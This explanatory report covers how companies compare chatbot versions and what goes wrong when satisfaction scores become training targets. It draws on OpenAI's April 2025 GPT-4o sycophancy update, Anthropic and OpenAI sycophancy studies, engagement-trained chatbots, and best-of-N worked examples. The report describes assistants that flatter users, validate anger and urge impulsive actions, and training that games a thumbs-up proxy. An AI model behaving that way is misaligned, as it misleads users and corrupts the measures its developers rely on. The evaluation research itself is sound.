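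A company that can't run two versions at once can compare them by replaying old conversations. Both versions receive the same conversation up to some point, and a classifier scores each version's next reply. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* is designed for comparisons like this. Replay keeps the users and topics the same, but no user acts on the new replies, so replay can't show whether the advice worked.

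### When the mix of conversations changes

Suppose an assistant satisfies 80% of people who want help with code and 60% of people who want personal advice. A new version has the same rates, but after its release more people ask for personal advice.

| | Coding share | Personal advice share | Satisfied, coding | Satisfied, personal advice | Satisfied, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 10% | 80% | 60% | 78% |
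| After | 75% | 25% | 80% | 60% | 75% |

The total is the sum of each type's share multiplied by its satisfaction rate:

- before: 0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 60 = 78
- after: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75

The three-point fall comes entirely from the change in the mix of conversations. The analyst can remove this effect by applying the old shares to the new rates, which gives 0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 60 = 78, the same as before. Weighting individual conversations makes the same correction. Each new coding conversation gets a weight of 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, and each new personal one gets 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. Out of 1,000 new conversations, the 600 satisfied coding users count as 720 and the 150 satisfied users seeking personal advice count as 60, for a total of 780.

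A change in the mix can also hide a real decline. If the shares had moved the other way, from 75/25 to 90/10, while both satisfaction rates fell by two points, the total would have risen from 75% to 76%.

When a new version improves on one type of conversation and gets worse on another, the corrected result depends on which mix the analyst chooses. Suppose satisfaction rises from 80% to 82% for coding and falls from 60% to 55% for personal advice. Overall satisfaction is then 1.3 points higher with the old 90/10 mix but 1.5 points lower with an even mix. Analysts should therefore report the separate rates beside any corrected total.

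Changes in what people ask about could have a large effect on measured rates. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of conversations where people asked what to do in their lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the total. If that share doubled and nothing else changed, including Claude, the overall rate would rise to about 11%.

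Reweighting corrects only for changes in the mix of categories the analyst has measured. Conversations within "personal advice" might shift from choosing gifts to ending marriages, and the correction would miss it. The new version may also change the mix itself. If people bring it more personal problems because it handles them well, reweighting removes part of the effect the company wants to know about. A randomised test can measure that part separately by comparing how many conversations of each type the users of each version start.

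### The rise in flagged Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues faced these problems when they looked for a trend in conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers used 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. They took about 43,000 from each full month and applied the same classifiers to all of them.

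The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion rose over the period, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. The warning signs also became more common. Moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress, reached about 4% of rated conversations. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs peaked at about 1% in August 2025 and then partly declined.

The rise in flagged rates roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to those models. Rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. High-risk topics also became more common, but that can't fully explain the rise, because flagged rates also rose within those topics.

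Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. Vulnerability rose more than any other warning sign, which fits either explanation. The release of a new model could have contributed indirectly by attracting different users or encouraging people to confide in it.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that better models may also have changed which conversations people rate. If fewer users complain about basic failures, everything else makes up a larger share of the ratings. The thumbs-up rate did rise, from 75.7% to 83.6%. But if that rise came only from fewer thumbs-downs, total ratings would have fallen by about 9%. That would raise a flagged rate of 4% to about 4.4%, so this effect couldn't explain a sharp increase.

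They also found that in months when mental health made up more of the ratings, the flagged rate within that topic was higher (a correlation of 0.92). This is weak evidence that users prefer such conversations, because two figures that both rise over 14 months will usually be highly correlated.

A gradual rise doesn't rule out the new models as the cause, since users may take months to move to a new version or to start confiding in it. A stronger test would be to replay the same 2024 conversations to the old and new models and compare their replies. This would measure differences in the models' behaviour, but not any change in what users chose to tell them.

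### OpenAI's before-and-after claims for GPT-5

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It then published results from real traffic, automated tests on difficult cases, and clinicians' ratings of replies.

| Area | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real traffic | Acceptable replies on hard cases, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
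|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The estimates from real traffic are the most relevant to ordinary users but also the least controlled. OpenAI was adding other safeguards at the same time, including routing some sensitive conversations to safer models, and it doesn't describe a randomised comparison for these figures. The conversations being measured are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such figures.

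The hard-case tests give both versions the same prompts, but the choice of prompts favours the new version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Suppose two equally good versions each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 50 of those prompts are the same for both. On a test made up of the 100 prompts the old version failed, the old version would score 0% and the new one 50%.

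This may partly explain why failures in the psychosis test fell by 89%, compared with 65% in real traffic. Tests OpenAI already used showed smaller gains. For example, the score on prompts about intent to self-harm rose from 0.874 to 0.933. OpenAI had also worked specifically on the areas the new tests covered, so larger gains there could be real.

The clinicians are a useful check because they did not rely on a model's judgment, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. They compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures do not measure the improvement between August and October.

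These results don't measure what happened to users, and they cover only sensitive conversations. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52% with the update. A version can therefore handle distress better but answer factual questions less reliably.

OpenAI's earlier launch of GPT-5 included a better-controlled comparison. According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary that quotes the model's safety report, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in early A/B tests on real traffic. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052, a reduction of 64%. The similar results make the improvement more credible, but both methods measure how the assistant behaved, not whether users benefited.

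More recently, Anthropic's guidance study compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 by replaying conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Each model continued the conversations as if the earlier replies were its own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Anthropic says it can't attribute the difference to its new training data, because much else changed between the models. It also says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

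OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and some written by people trying to provoke bad replies. This comparison, like Anthropic's, does not measure whether users benefited or became less reliant on the assistant.

### How a model's style affects the score

Some classifiers detect the assistant's style, such as the one Phang and colleagues used to find pet names in its messages. If a new version uses "sweetie" more often, this classifier will flag messages more often even if users behave as before. Comparisons should therefore report results from classifiers applied to users' messages separately.

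Hiding the assistant's messages from the classifier won't remove a warmer version's effect on expressed sentiment or satisfaction estimates, because users tend to pick up the assistant's tone in their own messages.

Companies do make such changes, sometimes without changing the model's name. A forum post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small additions such as "Good question". OpenAI said that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Even so, an analyst who labelled every conversation from that period "GPT-5" would be combining two styles, so each conversation's record should include the model's exact configuration and the date.

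*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a randomised test of three versions of a model, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The researchers had trained two of them to attract more "Love" reactions. These reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. After reading the replies, the researchers concluded that the training had mainly changed the model's personality.

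A company could separate style from substance by adding a third group that gets the old model with an instruction to match the new one's tone. Suppose satisfaction is 70% with the old version, 74% with the old version in the warmer tone, and 75% with the new version. Tone then appears to account for four of the five points gained, if the instruction changed nothing else. A warmer tone may bring real comfort in a conversation about grief, but it would do very little for the tenant whose letter has the wrong deadline.

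### New versions and users who switch

People may use a new version differently just because it is new, for example by trying it on harder problems or being more forgiving at first. An early advantage can then fade, as it did for the warmer chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested. Novelty can also lower a measure. Phang and colleagues found slightly fewer emotional cues in ChatGPT's new voice mode than in its older one, and suggested that users may not have been used to it yet.

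Analysts can plot the difference between versions against the number of days since each user's assignment. If the difference shrinks towards zero, the early result was mostly a novelty effect. Randomly assigning new users also helps, because the assistant is equally new to both groups.

Existing users may also miss the old version. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, about the reaction when OpenAI replaced its older models, notes that even users without delusions can form powerful bonds with a particular model. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, the heaviest voice users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. Users' mood may therefore drop after a release because they have lost a familiar companion, even if the new model is better. This explanation is more likely if the drop appears only among existing users.

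When users can switch versions, analysts should group them by the version they were originally assigned. Suppose 75% of users assigned to the old version are satisfied. Of those assigned to the new version, 70% stay with it and 30% switch back. The satisfaction rate is 80% among those who stay and 50% among those who switch back. Counting only those who stay makes the new version look five points better than the old one. Counting everyone assigned to it gives 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%, which is four points worse.

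Sometimes the product switches models automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions that take over when someone reaches a usage limit. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system may also switch models for individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics.

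When a router chooses the model for each message, one conversation can contain replies from several models. If analysts attribute each outcome to the model that wrote the last reply, the models that receive sensitive messages will seem to have the most distressed users, and the default model will look better because it passed those messages on. Heavy users will also get more replies from the smaller versions, because they reach usage limits more often. It is safer to compare complete systems, including the router, and to log which model wrote each reply.

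## What happens when the score becomes a training target

A company that uses a score to compare versions of an assistant can also use it to train the next version. Classifiers suit this purpose because training needs a rating for every answer, and users rate very few. But a classifier that tracks benefit fairly well in ordinary conversations can become inaccurate once a company trains a model to score highly on it.

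### How training widens the gap

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A reward signal can be a classifier's score or a preference model's prediction of which responses people would prefer. Training therefore favours responses that score well, whether or not they help the user.

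The effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler method, best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant drafts N answers and sends the one with the highest score. Suppose someone asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding, and the assistant writes three types of draft. The benefit figures are invented, and 0 means no help.

| Draft | Share of drafts | Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | Benefit to the user |
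|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| Sound and frank | 50% | 70% | +10 |
| Flattering | 10% | 90% | −5 |

A flattering draft wins if at least one of the N drafts is flattering, which has probability 1 − 0.9^N. A muddled draft wins only if all N are muddled, which has probability 0.4^N.

| Drafts compared | Flattering answer sent | Average chance of a thumbs-up | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
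| 1 | 10% | 52% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 66% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 4.6 |
| 8 | 57% | 81% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 81% | 86% | −2.2 |

Choosing the higher-scoring of two drafts helps the user because it mostly removes muddled answers. With more drafts, few muddled answers remain, and most of the further gain in the score comes from flattery. The thumbs-up rate rises throughout, so a company that watched only that rate would think its product was steadily improving.

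An ordinary validation study would have missed the problem. Across single drafts, the predicted thumbs-up rate has a respectable-looking correlation of 0.47 with benefit. That correlation comes from the difference between muddled and sound answers, and a sample of ordinary drafts contains few flattering ones.

The score in this example predicts thumbs-ups perfectly, but users like flattery, so training on the score encourages flattery. A classifier's mistakes cause other problems. If it overrates long answers, training will produce longer answers. More human ratings could correct that mistake, but they would not stop users from liking flattery.

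A model could also learn to flatter only the people whose messages suggest they want it. Suppose 2% of users start receiving flattery in 80% of answers instead of 10%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11.4%, which a company could easily overlook.

### Early experiments with engagement

Developers of social chatbots were already training on users' behaviour in 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe live tests at Chai, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained small models to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply, or press the button for a different one. The app drafted four replies each time and sent the highest-scoring one. The table compares three of these models with a baseline that had no scoring model.

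| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that made conversations longest was the least effective at bringing people back, so even two measures of engagement can favour different replies. Irvine and colleagues considered engagement the critical property of a social chatbot, and they did not study whether the people who returned were better off. Their preprint still has the placeholder "X%" where some results should be, but its retention tests compared large groups of new users.

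Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined how such rewards changed the replies. They trained classifiers to predict the user's next reaction, using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. For each test conversation, they generated 20 replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled undesirable behaviour.

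| What the classifier rewarded | Lead over the original, in percentage points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any answer from the user | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that some replies kept people talking by provoking them, but the evidence is only suggestive. The percentages look like counts out of 200 replies. If they are, chance could explain the rise in unfriendly replies and perhaps the rise in controversial ones. The fall in controversial replies under the "joyful" reward is harder to attribute to chance. That fall may also have a drawback, since the researchers note that avoiding controversy can prevent conversations about serious matters such as injustice.

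Praise in logs is also a noisy signal for training general assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* later found that users may be rewarding a model's personality or its compliance with a toxic request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure at a large company is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

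OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update.

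The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

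OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account includes a test of the new reward by itself, so the episode doesn't show how much of the change the ratings caused.

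It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. The first account describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes it as an additional reward signal in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought this was the first such reward and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

The live test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. The expert testers' doubts deserved more weight because they didn't depend on the same ratings.

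OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the live test looked good.
- Some updates would go first to users who had volunteered to try them and give feedback.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

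In its first account, OpenAI also said it would revise how it used feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It appears to have acted on its promise to test for sycophancy, since the GPT-5 safety report included sycophancy results. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether testers' doubts can now stop a release, because a blocked release may leave no public record.

### What users reward

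User ratings of Claude show why a company might get such a result unintentionally. Sharma and colleagues examined thumbs ratings for conversations that had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. All three groups had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

The ratings don't prove that users liked the risky part of the conversation. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. A user may have valued the attention or the practical detail and not noticed the risky part.

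Ratings fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by expressing regret, but not when users had adopted false beliefs. Thumbs ratings can therefore reveal some harms, but probably only those the user has noticed by the time of rating.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would discourage disempowering replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited such replies, for example by asking the assistant to make a moral judgment for the user, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies chose among them, and another Claude model judged whether the chosen replies were disempowering.

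Having the preference model choose from more replies barely changed how often it picked a disempowering one. This is better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but the model often passed over alternatives that left the decision to the user. The judge sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. Random errors like these would weaken any measured preference for or against disempowering replies, so the test can't rule out a modest preference in either direction. The prompts were also artificial and deliberately difficult.

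Morabito and colleagues found that users' expectations also affect their opinion of a model, so an advertising campaign could change the training signal even if the model's answers stayed the same.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Researchers have tested the effects of flattery on people directly, because ratings from logs can't measure them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery was in 11 models. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had answered yes to all of them. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did.

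The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that sided either with or against them. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

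| Experiment | Felt they were right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

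Participants therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

The effect of approving replies on people's judgments did not change significantly when the replies had a warm tone or when people were told that a person had written them. A company that trained its assistant to sound less gushing could therefore leave the main problem in place. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the effect.

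In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery because nobody received a neutral reply. Part of the difference between the groups may come from harsh criticism making people more apologetic. A neutral comparison would have been hard to build, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took attempts at neutral replies as mild approval.

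Whether approval harmed anyone also depends on who was at fault. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody had established fault in the live chats, so some participants may have owed no apology. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether the relationship suffered. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small drop in social satisfaction, which is consistent with the experiments' results, and their trial did include a neutral chatbot.

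### The case for learning from users

Companies should still pay attention to users. OpenAI regards thumbs-down ratings as useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. Its automated tests did not detect the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, but two days of monitoring real use, including user feedback, made the problem clear. A company that relied only on laboratory tests might have left the update in place for much longer.

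Real users also bring problems that test designers don't anticipate, such as the missing software in some of the coding sessions that Chen and colleagues studied. Pang and colleagues chose deployment data partly because current users resemble future users more closely than paid annotators do. Several of their signals improved the chatbot, according to independent judges, without anyone labelling the training conversations.

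Signs of failure may be more useful than signs of delight. At Chai, Irvine and colleagues trained scoring models on ratings from one to four stars. Models that predicted a rating of at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9% or 10%, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by about 1%, which could be due to chance. About 84% of ratings were already four stars, so the top rating barely distinguished good replies from acceptable ones. Conversation length is a weak measure of quality, but the same reasoning applies elsewhere. A complaint often identifies a specific fault that someone can check, such as a program that doesn't run.

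Training on complaints can penalise good answers. A user told that they owe a friend an apology may press thumbs-down, and a model trained only to avoid complaints would stop giving such advice. Before using low ratings in training, a company needs to separate complaints about mistakes from complaints about unwelcome advice.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to limit how much any single signal counts. Suppose the company in the wedding example also scores drafts on whether the advice is fair to both friends, giving frank drafts 90 and flattering ones 50. If thumbs-ups make up 60% of the combined score, a frank draft beats a flattering one by 78 points to 74. If they make up 70%, the flattering draft wins by 78 to 76.

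A modest change in weights can thus reverse what the model learns. In practice, scores vary from one draft to the next, so the reversal would be more gradual. Adding a reward that looks harmless alone is still risky, because every addition reduces the relative weight of the others. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened in April 2025. A company can reduce the risk by testing the full combination of rewards at several weights before release.

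Another safeguard is to evaluate the model with measures that weren't used in its training. A second classifier isn't enough if it relies on the same thank-yous as the first. The forum posts that Cheng and colleagues used are a better check because the verdict doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased, though it reflects the norms of one online community. For factual advice, the company can use questions with verified answers, such as what the deadline is for returning a deposit.

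A separate measure can lose its independence over time. If a company builds eight candidate versions and releases the one that scores best on that measure, it has done best-of-eight selection on the evaluation. The company should keep some tests that it doesn't use to choose between candidates, and replace them once developers start to optimize for them.

Delayed judgments are closer to what the company wants to know. A month after the conversation, the person who skipped the wedding could say whether they would still take the same advice. Such answers should count against flattery that users come to regret, but not against flattery they never recognise. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described approving chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so a later question about fairness might get the same answer. Answers to questions about events, such as whether the friends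 are speaking again, would depend less on the user's opinion of the assistant.

Users' delayed answers also take time to collect, and many people won't give them. A company could use a small random sample of these answers to correct a classifier's average score, as in prediction-powered inference. But it would need a new sample after each round of training, because the classifier's errors would probably change as the assistant's responses changed.

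The most cautious option is to use a score as an alarm. When low scores cluster around a topic, staff investigate and fix the cause instead of training the model to raise the score. A score can also work as a filter for individual answers. In the wedding example, suppose the assistant discards any draft with less than a 50% chance of a thumbs-up and picks at random from the rest. It then sends a frank answer five times out of six and a flattering one otherwise. The average benefit is 7.5, which is higher than any result from choosing the highest score, because the filter removes muddled answers without favouring flattering ones over frank ones.

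Even with the filter, flattery still rises from 10% to 17% of answers, and an alarm based on user reactions only works if a user is displeased. The tenant who wrote "Perfect, thank you so much!" would not have set it off. To catch her letter, the company would need to check the deadline directly.
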